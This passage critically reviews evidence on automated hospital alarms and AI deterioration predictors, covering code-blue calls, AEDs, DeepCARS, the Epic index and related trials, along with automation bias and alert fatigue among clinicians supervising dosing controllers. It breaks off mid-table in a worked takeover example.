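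At 10:18:41 on 26 November 2019, the system automatically called a code-blue team to a bed in Tower C. A manual call for the same bed followed one second later, probably because the nurse had pressed the button as the monitor instructs, and the system sent that call to a second team. If another patient had collapsed then, both teams would have been running to the same bed. Merging calls made for the same bed within a few minutes of each other would prevent this.

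False calls waste the team's time and also put other patients at risk, because the team may be busy when another patient needs it. With a genuine call every 65 hours and half an hour spent on each, the chance that a new call arrives while the team is busy is under 1%. At six calls a day, it is about 12%.

Six calls a day may be plausible. The published extract of the hospital's log shows six activations at four locations in under 22 hours, compared with one every three days in Lyu and colleagues' study. That day may have been unusual, and some of the calls may have been tests. But the two sources also count different things. Lyu and colleagues excluded false activations, including accidental button presses and wrongly confirmed readings, and HIMSS describes similar exclusions from the hospital's count of arrests. This is the right way to count arrests, but it leaves out how often the team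 responded to a false alarm, which is what another hospital would most want to know before copying the system.

### Automated defibrillators

When a patient's heart stops, the first person at the bed is usually a nurse who isn't trained to read heart rhythms (Wurmb, Vollmer and colleagues, 2015, *Monitoring of in-hospital cardiac arrest events with the focus on Automated External Defibrillators*). An automated external defibrillator (AED) reads the rhythm instead. The nurse sticks two pads on the patient's chest, and the device analyzes the heart's electrical signal for several seconds. If it finds ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers without pumping, or a very fast ventricular rhythm, it charges and tells the nurse to deliver a shock. For other rhythms, it tells the nurse to continue chest compressions.

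Speed matters when a shock can help. *Automated external cardioversion defibrillation monitoring in cardiac arrest* cites survival of 38% when the shock came within three minutes and 21% when it came later. But only about a quarter of arrests in hospital start with a rhythm that a shock can treat. In Lyu and colleagues' study, 4 of 27 did.

Most AEDs require staff to stop chest compressions on every patient while the device analyses the heart rhythm, because compressions disturb the electrical signal. Blood flow to the heart collapses within seconds and takes several compressions to build up again. *Community Cardiac Arrest as a Challenge for Emergency Medical Services in Poland* examined recordings from AEDs in public places and found an average of 7 seconds between the end of the analysis and the shock, with another analysis two minutes later. If the analysis takes 10 seconds and nobody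 resumes compressions while the device charges, the pause lasts 17 seconds, or 14% of a two-minute cycle. A trained team with a manual defibrillator can charge it during compressions and stop for only a few seconds to check the rhythm.

*Automated external defibrillators and survival after in-hospital cardiac arrest* (Chan, Krumholz and colleagues, 2010) compared outcomes for 11,695 patients in a US registry. MDedge reported that the study covered 204 hospitals and that staff used an AED in 39% of the arrests. Of the patients treated with an AED, 16.3% survived to leave hospital, compared with 19.3% of the others. After adjustment for differences between the patients, survival was 15% lower with an AED.

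Among patients whose rhythm a shock couldn't treat, 10.4% survived with an AED and 15.4% without one. The device made no difference to survival in patients with a treatable rhythm. This pattern would be expected if pauses in compressions did the harm, because patients with untreatable rhythms lose compressions and can't benefit from a shock. The study can't prove this, since hospitals didn't assign the devices at random and may have put them on wards where help took longer to arrive.

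In InSight+'s *Hospital heart attack findings a shock* (2010), Perth cardiologist Peter Thompson said that critical care areas with well-trained staff don't need AEDs, and contrasted them with wards and clinics far from the resuscitation team. Under current British guidance, patients with a treatable rhythm should get a shock within three minutes, and all hospital staff should be able either to attach an AED and follow its prompts or to use a manual defibrillator. On an ordinary ward, an AED makes most sense until the resuscitation team arrives. A team that can read the rhythm should then take over with a manual defibrillator.

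### Machines that compress the chest

Mechanical devices can also do the compressions, either by pushing a piston onto the breastbone or by tightening a band around the chest. They keep a constant depth and rate, while people tire within minutes and have to take turns. But staff must stop compressions at least briefly to fit the device, and if the arrest ends quickly, the steadier compressions have little time to make up for the interruption.

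Better compressions have not led to better survival. Flint (2025), in *AHA vs. Mechanical CPR Devices in Cardiac Arrest*, summarises the American Heart Association's 2025 position that no evidence shows mechanical devices improve on compressions by hand. The association advises against routine use but makes exceptions where staff can't keep up good compressions or would be in danger, as in a moving ambulance. Berg (2025) reports that the international panel that reviews resuscitation research still suggests not using the devices routinely, but accepts that they are useful in specific situations. In a hospital, those could include a long resuscitation with too few people to take turns, or one that has to continue while doctors open a blocked heart artery under X-ray.

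## Judging whether automatic calls prevent arrests and deaths

The Singapore hospital's rate of cardiac arrests was 14.6% lower in the year after it automated its code-blue calls than in the year before. Khan and colleagues report a relative risk of 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.34). The true effect could be anything from a 45% fall to a 34% rise, so the study doesn't show that the automatic calls prevented any arrests.

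At about 40,000 admissions a year, the two rates (1.03 and 0.88 per 1,000) amount to only about 41 and 35 arrests a year. By the formula used earlier for mortality trials, reliably detecting a real fall of that size would take about 665,000 admissions before the change and as many after it. A hospital this big would need nearly 17 years to reach each total.

### How much of the Singapore fall came first

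The hospital's own case study, published by HIMSS, reports a larger improvement because it starts from the hospital's first year, when the rate was 1.65.

| Period | How staff called the team | Arrests per 1,000 admissions |
|---|---|---|
| First year | Button, for arrests only | 1.65 |
| August 2015 to February 2017 (includes the first year) | Button, for arrests only | 1.41 |
| March 2017 to February 2018 | Button, also for peri-arrest criteria | 1.03 |
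| March 2018 to February 2019 | Automatic call added | 0.88 |
| March 2019 to February 2020 | Automatic call added | 0.84 |

The figure fell by almost half, from 1.65 to 0.88, but four fifths of the drop came before automation, when nurses still pressed the button themselves.

Even the peri-arrest criteria may deserve little of the credit. If the rate was 1.65 over the first 12 months and averaged 1.41 over all 19, the last seven months must have been much better:

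(19 × 1.41 − 12 × 1.65) ÷ 7 ≈ 1.0

If admissions were steady, arrests had already dropped to about 1.0 per 1,000 before nurses were told to call early. The drop could be due to staff gaining experience at a newly opened hospital. The first year may also have been unusually bad, since hospitals tend to start safety projects after bad years, and the next year is usually better anyway.

The case study also reports that nearly 70% of patients with a peri-arrest call went home, compared with 23% of those whose hearts had stopped. But patients whose hearts are still beating do better in any hospital, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of calling early. Survival after an arrest roughly doubled once calls were automatic (relative risk 2.13, confidence interval 0.65 to 6.93), but this estimate is very uncertain because the 23% who went home were only eight of 35 patients.

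### Eleven hospitals in New Jersey

The RWJBarnabas study, published in *NEJM AI* in July 2026, is much larger. It covers 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals that began sending the Epic index's red alerts straight to their rapid response teams. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, 23.1% of high-risk patients died in hospital before the change and 18.6% after. After adjustment for risk, the odds of death fell by 18%.

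The unadjusted odds fell by 24%, so the later patients were probably somewhat less ill to begin with:

odds ratio = (18.6 ÷ 81.4) ÷ (23.1 ÷ 76.9) ≈ 0.76

An 18% fall still seems too large for the alerts alone to have caused. After the change, about 12 more high-risk stays in every 100 had a rapid response call, and deaths fell by 4.5 per 100. If the extra calls accounted for the whole fall, more than one in three of them prevented a death, or more than one in four using the adjusted result. Some calls that would have happened anyway probably came sooner, which would help, but few hospital treatments save lives at anything like that rate.

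The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and messages to the teams. Stephen O'Mahony, one of the senior authors, said the benefit came from "the partnership around the algorithm", not the algorithm itself.

Much else changed at these hospitals. *RWJBarnabas Initiatives Reduce Hospital Mortality Rate by 20%* (Cheney, 2024) describes a sepsis alert with a standard set of orders, a team at each hospital that reviewed deaths for lessons, and efforts to improve ventilator care and make sure intensive care had enough staff and beds. The group started this work as it came out of the pandemic.

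The dates are the main reason for doubt. The pilot began at one hospital in May 2023, three more hospitals tested the index later that year, and the whole group had it from March 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review. In June 2024, when most of the hospitals had had the index for about three months, the group's chief medical officer told Cheney that deaths had fallen by 20% in two years. Deaths were evidently already falling for other reasons, so anyone comparing deaths before and after the index was introduced can mistakenly credit it with the rest of that decline.

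A staggered rollout helps with this problem because researchers can compare hospitals that have the tool with hospitals still waiting for it. It helps less when most hospitals start together, as they did here. Any other improvement across the group in spring 2024 would look like an effect of the alerts.

Another difficulty is that the study followed only patients with high scores, a group that can change without anyone's health changing. Suppose 1,000 patients pass 60 before the rollout and 231 die. Afterwards nurses record their assessments more fully, and 280 less sick patients who would previously have scored 58 or 59 also pass 60. If seven of them die, the death rate drops from 23.1% to 18.6% (238 of 1,280), even though no lives were saved. Risk adjustment would remove part of this effect, but only to the extent that the record shows the extra patients were less sick.

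Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. Pennic takes this as proof that earlier visits prevent escalation, but the result could be the same if the extra visits changed little.

### Comparing alerts that staff acted on with alerts they didn't

The most striking claims are about DeepCARS, the South Korean arrest predictor. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, followed 35,627 ward admissions at Inha University Hospital during 2023. The program raised an alert in 2,906 of them. The researchers split these patients by whether staff reassessed or treated them within 24 hours.

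| | Staff acted (1,409) | Staff did not act (1,497) |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest on the ward | 15 (1.06%) | 31 (2.07%) |
| Death in hospital | 24 (1.70%) | 41 (2.74%) |

After adjustment, the risk of arrest was 46% lower in the first group and the risk of death 35% lower. But this comparison would favour the first group even if the response were useless, because patients enter that group only if they avoid an arrest until somebody acts. A patient who arrests an hour after the alert, before a nurse has had time to respond, counts as an arrest under usual care. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias.

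Imagine 1,000 alerted patients, 20 of whom will arrest whatever anyone does, 10 in the first 12 hours and 10 later. Staff act on half of the patients, always exactly 12 hours after the alert. All 10 early arrests then go into the "did not act" group. The later ones divide evenly:

staff acted: 5 arrests in 495 patients = 1.0%

staff did not act: 15 arrests in 505 patients = 3.0%

In the hypothetical example, an ineffective response appears to prevent two thirds of arrests. In the real study, counting very few arrests in the wrong group would be enough to produce the whole result. If seven of the 31 arrests in the second group belonged in the first, the two rates would be practically equal.

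The survival curves have a similar fault. They start at the alert for usual care but at the response for the other group, so deaths in the hours just after the alert count only against usual care.

The groups also differed in more ordinary ways. The rapid response team worked from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, about a third of the week, and many of the patients nobody acted on came in outside those hours, when there were fewer staff. Those patients were also older. The researchers had no data on patients' other illnesses.

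Park and colleagues also excluded patients with a do-not-resuscitate order. If that includes orders written after the alert, it could be a serious problem, because doctors may discuss such orders when the team visits. The study would then exclude the sickest patients whom the team visited but keep those it didn't visit. Only 0.26% of admissions in the study ended in death, which is surprisingly low for a large teaching hospital and suggests that the study left out most dying patients.

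The study reports that outcomes were ten times worse when staff took 20 to 24 hours to respond than when they took less than four. Immortal time can't explain that difference, because a patient who gets a late response has survived longer without an arrest. But there were only 15 arrests and 24 deaths among all the patients staff acted on, so a tenfold difference between two subgroups depends on a few patients.

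A fairer comparison would group patients by something decided before anyone could respond. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients in New York that compared patients whose alerts reached staff with patients whose alerts the software created but did not send. That study wasn't randomised either, but how fast a patient deteriorated could not affect which group they were in.

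### Sixty-three alerted patients for each arrest

The Inha figures are more useful for measuring the burden of alarms, since that calculation doesn't depend on how the researchers split the patients:

2,906 alerted admissions ÷ 46 arrests ≈ 63

The program therefore alerted staff to about eight new patients a day, and one in 63 of these patients later had an arrest on the ward. There were more alerts than patients because the same patient could trigger several. The program also missed 24 of the hospital's 70 ward arrests, or about a third.

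The Inha figure looks far worse than the Yale figures in the previous section, where about four to nine stays had an alert for each deterioration caught. This is partly because Yale also counted moves to intensive care, which are much more common than arrests. Some of the 62 Inha patients who didn't arrest were certainly ill enough to need a visit.

If the response works as well as Park and colleagues report, lowering the risk of arrest from 2.07% to 1.06%, staff would have to respond to about 99 patients to prevent one arrest. At 20 minutes each (an illustrative figure), that is 33 hours of work. Most hospitals would gladly spend that time, given that only about a quarter of Korean patients survive an arrest. If the true effect is a quarter as large, preventing one arrest would take more than 130 hours, and the money might be better spent on extra nurses for the night shift.

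### Three hospitals before and after DeepCARS

Kim and colleagues avoided immortal time bias in their study of three smaller Korean hospitals by comparing all admissions before DeepCARS was introduced with all admissions afterward. Ward arrests fell by 21% after adjustment (confidence interval 4 to 35%) and deaths by 15% (10 to 21%).

Their published counts give a more complicated picture when set against the number of admissions:

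| Per 10,000 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ward arrests | 14.4 | 11.5 |
| Arrests followed by death or severe brain damage | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Arrests followed by good recovery | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| All deaths in hospital | 126 | 105 |

The drop in arrests was entirely in those that patients recovered from well. Arrests that ended in death or severe brain damage were as common as before. Kim and colleagues suggest that the program helped staff prevent the more reversible arrests but not the hopeless ones. That is possible, and preventing an arrest is a benefit even for someone who would have survived it. But this pattern means that the drop in arrests can't explain why fewer patients died.

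The fall in deaths is hard to attribute to the alerts. After adjustment, there were roughly 170 fewer deaths than expected among 93,828 admissions, but the program raised an alert in only 1,240 of those admissions. To account for the fall, the alerts would have had to save about one in seven of the patients they identified, at hospitals with no team to send. After an alert, patients got critical care about 16 hours sooner and stronger antibiotics about three hours sooner, but both differences could be due to chance.

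The sepsis results show how a change in who gets counted can exaggerate a benefit. The death rate among patients with sepsis fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%, but the share of admissions that met the definition of sepsis rose from 4.3% to 5.6%. As a share of all admissions, sepsis deaths fell by only 12%. If doctors were testing for infection more readily and finding milder cases, the death rate among sepsis patients would drop even if treatment had not improved.

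Timing is also a problem here because a national disruption of South Korean healthcare in 2024 overlapped with almost all of the "after" period at one hospital and probably changed who was admitted there. When the researchers compared matched patients from the same hospital and year, deaths were still lower with DeepCARS (risk ratio 0.71, confidence interval 0.57 to 0.89). The result for arrests was similar to the main one but too imprecise to be useful (0.73, 0.40 to 1.32).

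### What earlier studies and randomised trials found

Hospitals had good reason to hope that software would do better than paper scores and response teams, which had disappointed. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, an overview of reviews, describes the evidence on deaths as mixed and mostly non-randomised. Automating a paper score wasn't enough by itself in a 2019 study cited by Park and colleagues, where automatic NEWS alerts changed neither deaths nor transfers to intensive care. Park and colleagues blame the number of alerts.

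The study that did most to revive interest came from Kaiser Permanente, a large American health group. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found that deaths within 30 days of an alert were 16% lower in the group with the system (relative risk 0.84, confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). This is a better measure than deaths in hospital, which the New Jersey study used, because a hospital can lower its own death rate by discharging dying patients to a hospice. But alongside the software, Kaiser had nurses in a remote centre review the alerts before passing them on, and the hospitals reorganised their response teams and added staff.

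The Stanford study of the Epic index, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, compared patients who scored just below an alert threshold with those who scored just above it. The two groups were almost equally ill, but only the higher-scoring group triggered an alert, so a sudden change in outcomes at the threshold was probably due to the alert. Among 9,938 patients in 2021 and 2022, the alert was associated with a drop of 10.4 percentage points in a combined outcome of rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and arrests.

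This method handles differences between patients well, but it applies only to patients near the threshold, and the combined outcome is hard to interpret. At Stanford, an alert prompted the patient's own nurse and doctor to talk, so fewer calls to the rapid response team counted as success, whereas in New Jersey more calls did. Either could be right for its hospital, but the number of calls doesn't measure whether patients are better off.

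Randomised trials would provide stronger evidence, and at least two large ones have reported results. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes both. In the first, CoMET, a screen showed staff each patient's predicted risk, and outcomes did not improve. The second, CONCERN, used a program that analyses nurses' notes and charting, which tend to change when a nurse is worried about a patient. NEJM Journal Watch reports that, across 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions, 0.55% of patients died in units with the program, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death per 250 admissions.

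CONCERN is the best evidence so far that a warning score can save lives. The size of the effect calls for some caution, since it would mean that a better warning could have prevented more than 40% of deaths on these wards. The hospitals that tested the program had also largely developed it, so it may work less well elsewhere. Both trials gave ward staff information and let them decide whether to call for help, so they don't show what happens when a computer makes the call.

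Why CoMET failed matters for DeepCARS because both systems displayed a score that nobody had to act on. The Korean three-hospital study of DeepCARS cites CoMET's weaker predictions, the pandemic and the way staff received the information as reasons for the failure. CoMET failed in a randomised trial, while DeepCARS apparently succeeded in a before-and-after study. Better predictions and staff training in what the score meant may account for the difference, but before-and-after studies also tend to produce more favourable results than randomised trials do.

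### How a weak score can go with fewer deaths

In the Yale comparison by Edelson and colleagues, the Epic index was among the weakest of six scores, performing worse than even NEWS. Yet the New Jersey hospitals that used it reported one of the largest published reductions in deaths.

The two findings are compatible, because a forecast saves nobody until someone acts on it:

deaths prevented = deteriorating patients × share flagged × share of those treated sooner × share of those saved by it

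At the higher thresholds in the Yale comparison, eCART caught 76% of deteriorations and the Epic index caught 54%. Suppose one hospital shows eCART scores on a screen, and staff treat a fifth of the flagged patients sooner. Another sends a team whenever the Epic index flags a patient, and three fifths are treated sooner (both shares are invented). Out of 1,000 deteriorating patients, the first hospital would treat about 150 sooner and the second about 320. Even if eCART caught every deterioration, the first hospital would treat only 200 sooner.

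This is probably part of the explanation, and it fits Kaiser's results too. If most of the benefit comes from the team's response rather than the forecast, a hospital might do as well by sending its team to every patient with a NEWS of 7 or more, without buying software. The New Jersey study has no comparison group treated this way. It also can't rule out that deaths were already falling and that neither the forecast nor the response had much effect.

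To separate the two, a hospital would need to change one while keeping the other the same. Kaiser and RWJBarnabas changed both at once.

### VITAL-MD and the rival explanations

The VITAL-MD trial, whose protocol Kim, Kim and colleagues published in October 2026, mainly changes the forecasting method. Four Korean hospitals replaced their warning scores with DeepCARS but kept the same response teams and working hours. Each hospital set its alert threshold to produce about as many alerts as before.

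The trial uses a stepped-wedge design, in which every hospital eventually gets the program and chance decides the order. The year had five phases of 2.4 months:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 | Phase 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | Old score | DeepCARS | DeepCARS | DeepCARS | DeepCARS |
| Second hospital | Old score | Old score | DeepCARS | DeepCARS | DeepCARS |
| Third hospital | Old score | Old score | Old score | DeepCARS | DeepCARS |
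| Fourth hospital | Old score | Old score | Old score | Old score | DeepCARS |

In phase 3, two hospitals have DeepCARS and two don't, so the researchers can distinguish the program's effect from that of a nationwide event.

The design also avoids the flaw in the Inha study. Before each hospital switched, the software calculated scores without showing them to staff. The researchers can therefore compare all patients who would have triggered an alert with all who did, whether or not anybody responded. A patient who arrests five minutes after an alert is still counted in the right group. Vital signs determine which patients are compared, so changes in how doctors record diagnoses have little effect on the comparison.

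Other explanations for a fall in ward arrests are harder to exclude, because an arrest on the ward counts only if staff attempt resuscitation there. Arrests can fall because more patients have orders against resuscitation, or because patients move to intensive care and arrest there instead. The trial records both kinds of change, along with all deaths in hospital, and each explanation should leave a different pattern:

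| Reason for fewer ward arrests | Orders against resuscitation | Moves to intensive care | Deaths in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier treatment works | Little change | May rise or fall | Fall |
| More patients decline resuscitation | Rise | Little change | Little change |
| Arrests happen in intensive care instead | Little change | Rise | Little change |

Real results will probably be a mixture. A do-not-resuscitate order can also be a good outcome if it spares a dying patient unwanted chest compressions, but it isn't a prevented death.

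The trial's main weakness is its size. The researchers assumed that 6.7% of alerted patients would have an arrest without DeepCARS and that the program would cut this by 40%. At Inha, 2.07% of alerted patients had an arrest when nobody acted on the alert. The assumption also conflicts with Inha's overall arrest rate. If 10% of admissions trigger an alert, as the researchers expect, and 6.7% of those patients have an arrest, the hospitals would have at least 6.7 arrests per 1,000 admissions, whereas Inha had about 2.

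Detecting a 40% reduction takes about 1,100 patients per group at a rate of 6.7% and about 3,700 at 2.07%, by the simple formula for comparing two groups. The stepped-wedge design needs more in both cases because patients in the same hospital resemble one another. The trial's planned total was 7,002 alerted patients, so it could easily miss a real benefit if arrests are as rare as they were at Inha. Having only four hospitals adds uncertainty because one unusual hospital can sway the result.

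Inha is one of the four hospitals, although under the protocol hospitals qualified only if they had not used DeepCARS before. Its staff trained and practiced with the program throughout 2023. If they kept any habits from that year, care during the "old score" phase was better than it would otherwise have been, which would make DeepCARS look less effective.

VUNO, which makes DeepCARS, employs several of the researchers and hosts the trial's database. Its staff can't see the outcomes until the data are final, and outside statisticians do the analysis. The last patients entered the trial in March 2026, and the team expects results in 2027.

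## Supervising the machine and taking over from it

A nurse who titrates norepinephrine by hand checks the patient's blood pressure to choose the next dose. When a controller chooses the dose, she checks only that nothing has gone wrong, and on most nights she finds no problem. Automatic calls change ward work similarly, because spotting a dangerous reading no longer depends on the nurse alone.

### How staff come to rely on a machine too much

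The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) warns manufacturers that users may come to trust an automated device too much. The risks it lists include automation bias, complacency and loss of skill.

Automation bias means following the machine when other information shows that it is wrong. For example, a finger cuff might read a MAP of 52 mmHg and the controller might keep raising the dose, although the patient is warm and alert. The nurse can see that the reading doesn't match the patient's condition but lets the pump continue.

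Complacency starts earlier, when staff stop looking for such contradictions. On her first night with a controller, a nurse might check the height of the pressure transducer every hour. By the tenth night she might check it once a shift, which causes no trouble until somebody raises the bed at 3 a.m. and leaves the transducer at the wrong height. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that people catch fewer failures when a system is more reliable, and that even with an unreliable system they catch fewer than when they do the task by hand. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch errors when they have several tasks at once and are near the end of a shift. Both are common in intensive care.

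This makes better controllers harder to supervise. Joosten's early version lost contact with its pump about once every eight hours, so anyone watching it expected trouble. A version that runs for weeks without a fault is much safer, but the nurse beside it gets no practice at noticing faults.

Staff can also assume that a patient is safe because the machine hasn't raised an alarm. The Singapore call system has no threshold for consciousness, so a patient who slowly becomes hard to wake doesn't trigger a call. A nurse who assumes that the system would have called may not check on him until the next round. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* (2026) counts this as a form of automation bias. It is harder to catch than a wrong dose because there is no output to disagree with. People are reportedly most inclined to accept a machine's judgement when it reports that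 a case is normal.

The slowest change is loss of skill. After a year with a controller, a nurse may lose her feel for how much a patient's blood pressure changes when the dose goes up by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute. She may not notice the loss, a possibility that *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* raises for AI assistance in general. Nobody seems to have measured this in nurses who use norepinephrine controllers, so the concern is based on experience with other automation, such as autopilots.

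### When most alerts are false

Too many false alerts have the opposite effect on staff. At Mott Children's Hospital in Michigan, automatic sepsis alerts in the children's ICU went off more than twice as often as was useful, according to *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*. Many came after staff had recognised the sepsis, and routine breathing treatments set off about 15% of the alerts. Many junior doctors in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026) found sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful.

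Ignoring such alerts is a reasonable response to experience. At Inha, one alerted patient in 63 went on to have a cardiac arrest on the ward, so a nurse who expected no arrest after any alert would have been right about the other 62. Telling her to be more vigilant won't change those odds. Fewer and better alerts would, but raising the threshold also means that more sick patients trigger no alert, which makes it more harmful to assume that a patient without an alert is well.

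In *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital that was introducing AI risk scores and prompts. Alert fatigue was more strongly linked to the intention to override alerts than anything else the questionnaire measured. The survey has no data on actual overrides because the hospital couldn't supply records of them.

The same survey classed 27% of the nurses as over-trusting AI, 41% as having balanced trust and 32% as resisting it. These figures are weaker than they look because the researchers sorted the nurses by fatigue, distress, workload, sleep, resilience and how safe they felt speaking up, not by their answers about trust. The groups may well differ in trust, but a nurse could land in the "over-trust" group without having said that she trusts the AI.

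### Doctors who get dosing advice

Most experiments in this area have tested doctors with AI advice rather than nurses with a controller. The simplest experiments use written cases. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues showed 86 intensive care doctors 16 patient cases each on a computer and asked them to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor. Depending on the case, a doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, a dose suggested by an AI, or an AI-suggested dose with a list of the measurements that had influenced it most.

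The AI's suggestion shifted prescriptions by an average of 90 ml of fluid an hour and 0.05 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute, compared with what doctors prescribed for the same patient without advice. That vasopressor shift is as large as the starting dose at Danderyd. Adding an explanation to the suggestion made no real difference (the shifts were 85 ml and 0.05 micrograms).

Seeing other doctors' doses shifted prescriptions by 70 ml and 0.04. The paper reports that the AI's influence was statistically significant and the colleagues' was not. But the averages are so close that this is weak evidence that doctors defer more to a machine than to each other. The experiment also can't show whether the AI's influence was good or bad, since nobody knows the right doses for these patients.

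Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, ran a more realistic test in a simulation suite in London. Thirty-eight ICU doctors examined a mannequin, read its chart and monitor, and prescribed both drugs for the next hour. The researchers then showed them made-up advice, which the doctors believed came from an AI, and let them change their prescription. Each doctor treated six patients, and in two cases the advice was unsafe, such as a much higher vasopressor dose for a patient with leaky heart valves and raised blood pressure.

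The researchers also asked whether the doctor would stop the dose if a machine were about to give it automatically, which brings the experiment closer to closed-loop control.

| | Safe advice (152 cases) | Unsafe advice (76 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop the dose | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor wanted a senior or second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in fluid (ml per hour) | 80 | 40 |
| Average change in vasopressor (micrograms/kg/min) | 0.01 | 0.08 |

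Doctors would have let 17% of the unsafe doses through. The paper's summary reports that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but that figure includes doctors who would not have stopped the dose and only asked for a second opinion. Doctors wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any advice, so a request didn't always mean they had spotted the danger.

Unsafe advice also shifted the vasopressor dose doctors chose by 0.08 on average, partly because the advised dose was so far from what they had in mind. The doctors whose doses shifted most tended to ask for a second opinion. Even so, doctors can refuse an extreme dose and still give more than they would have chosen alone.

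Doctors would probably catch less of the unsafe advice in real care than they did in the experiment, where a third of the advice was unsafe and most of that was extreme. The doctors in the experiment also had no time pressure and knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on current patients. If only one recommendation in 100 were unsafe and doctors behaved the same way, they would stop about 35 safe doses for every unsafe one. They would soon get tired of that and probably begin to approve doses without much thought.

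Nineteen of the doctors wore glasses that tracked where they looked. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, found that doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen more often when its advice was unsafe (962 times per case, compared with 704). Almost all of the extra looks went to the recommended dose. The explanations beside it got slightly more attention, but the difference was too small to establish with 19 doctors. The doctors noticed that something was wrong with the dose, but Festor and colleagues add that they did not look at the patient's monitor or chart any more than they did after safe advice.

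The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings had no relation to how much they looked at the explanations. Asking hospital staff whether they like an explanation is therefore a poor way to find out whether it protects patients. Explanations that send the reader back to the evidence may do better. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) supports this for chest X-rays, where the evidence is in the same picture as the explanation.

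Evidence from real care is scarcer and less reassuring. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of the cases, and in a tenth it led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting. A wrong label is easier to miss than an absurd dose, and more like the errors a good dosing system would make.

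No published experiment seems to have timed nurses' responses to a failing norepinephrine controller. The nearest evidence comes from a simulated blocked infusion in IVTeam's *Review of intravenous device occlusion during syringe pump use*. Sixteen trainee anaesthetists had to work out why the patient's blood pressure had fallen and fix the problem. Eleven opened the line without first releasing the pressure in the syringe, which sends the trapped drug into the patient at once. Ten of the 16 already knew how to handle a blockage, but only three of those did it correctly.

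### Does an automatic call remove hesitation?

According to the Singapore hospital's case study, automation "minimised hesitation and doubts amongst junior doctors and nurses". This is plausible, but HIMSS does not report how many calls nurses hesitated to make.

The hospital could check its own log for automatic calls with no button press soon afterwards, because the nurse may not have made those calls herself. The published extract contains two automatic calls, and only the one at 5:25 in the morning has no press after it. That call is the last line of the extract, so any later press would not appear.

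Inexperience may not be the main reason for late calls. The studies that Fitzgerald and colleagues reviewed have mixed results on whether junior or senior nurses call more often. Several found that experienced nurses call more, because they feel less intimidated by the team and trust their judgement. Some researchers suggest that junior nurses also worry about losing the chance to learn to manage sick patients themselves.

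An automatic call helps a nurse who is afraid of raising a false alarm, because she can say that the computer called. But a false call based on wrongly entered vital signs can be traced to the nurse who confirmed them. Calling may also become harder when the automatic limits don't cover the patient's problem, because the nurse then has to summon five people on her own judgement while the system shows nothing wrong.

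Hesitation can also protect patients. In the London simulation, junior doctors wanted a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%. The juniors stopped or referred 94% of unsafe doses and the seniors 91%, so the juniors' doubts may have made up for their inexperience. A good system would make it easier to ask for help without making staff less willing to question a dose.

A nurse may also feel bound to follow an alert that she thinks is wrong. Suppose a sepsis alert comes with an order for a litre of fluid for a patient on dialysis, who can't get rid of it. The nurse sees the problem, but feels pressure to give the fluid because of the protocol and the fear of blame. Detailed accounts of such cases are hard to find in the literature. Clej and colleagues asked nurses whether they felt "pressured to follow a system-generated recommendation that conflicts with my clinical judgment",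 but they combined the answers with nine other items into a distress score, which doesn't show how many nurses felt this pressure.

In that survey, the nurses who felt least safe speaking up had the strongest intention to override alerts. They may dismiss alerts quietly, which is worse than disagreeing openly because nobody learns whether the alert or the nurse was wrong.

How firmly a hospital should insist that staff follow an alert depends on what the alert triggers. An unnecessary code blue wastes the team's time, but giving a dialysis patient a litre of fluid they don't need can put them on a ventilator. It makes sense to let the call go out despite a nurse's doubts, while a treatment order should wait until someone has answered them.

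### A takeover at the dose ceiling

The hardest moment for a supervisor comes when the controller reaches its limit. Suppose a controller is holding MAP at 66 mmHg in a 70 kg patient with septic shock. The norepinephrine dose was 0.12 micrograms per kilogram per minute at 3 a.m. and 0.22 at 5 a.m. It is now rising by 0.01 every minute, and the controller's maximum is 0.50. The nurse has another patient and hasn't changed a norepinephrine dose by hand all night.

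For simplicity, this example assumes that each dose change acts all at once after four minutes, and that MAP falls by 1 mmHg for every 0.01 the dose is below what the patient needs. The controller sounds an alarm only when MAP falls below 65. Minute 0 is 6 a.m., and all the figures are illustrative.

| Minute | MAP (mmHg) | Dose ordered | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 66 | 0.40 | Nothing on the monitor looks wrong |
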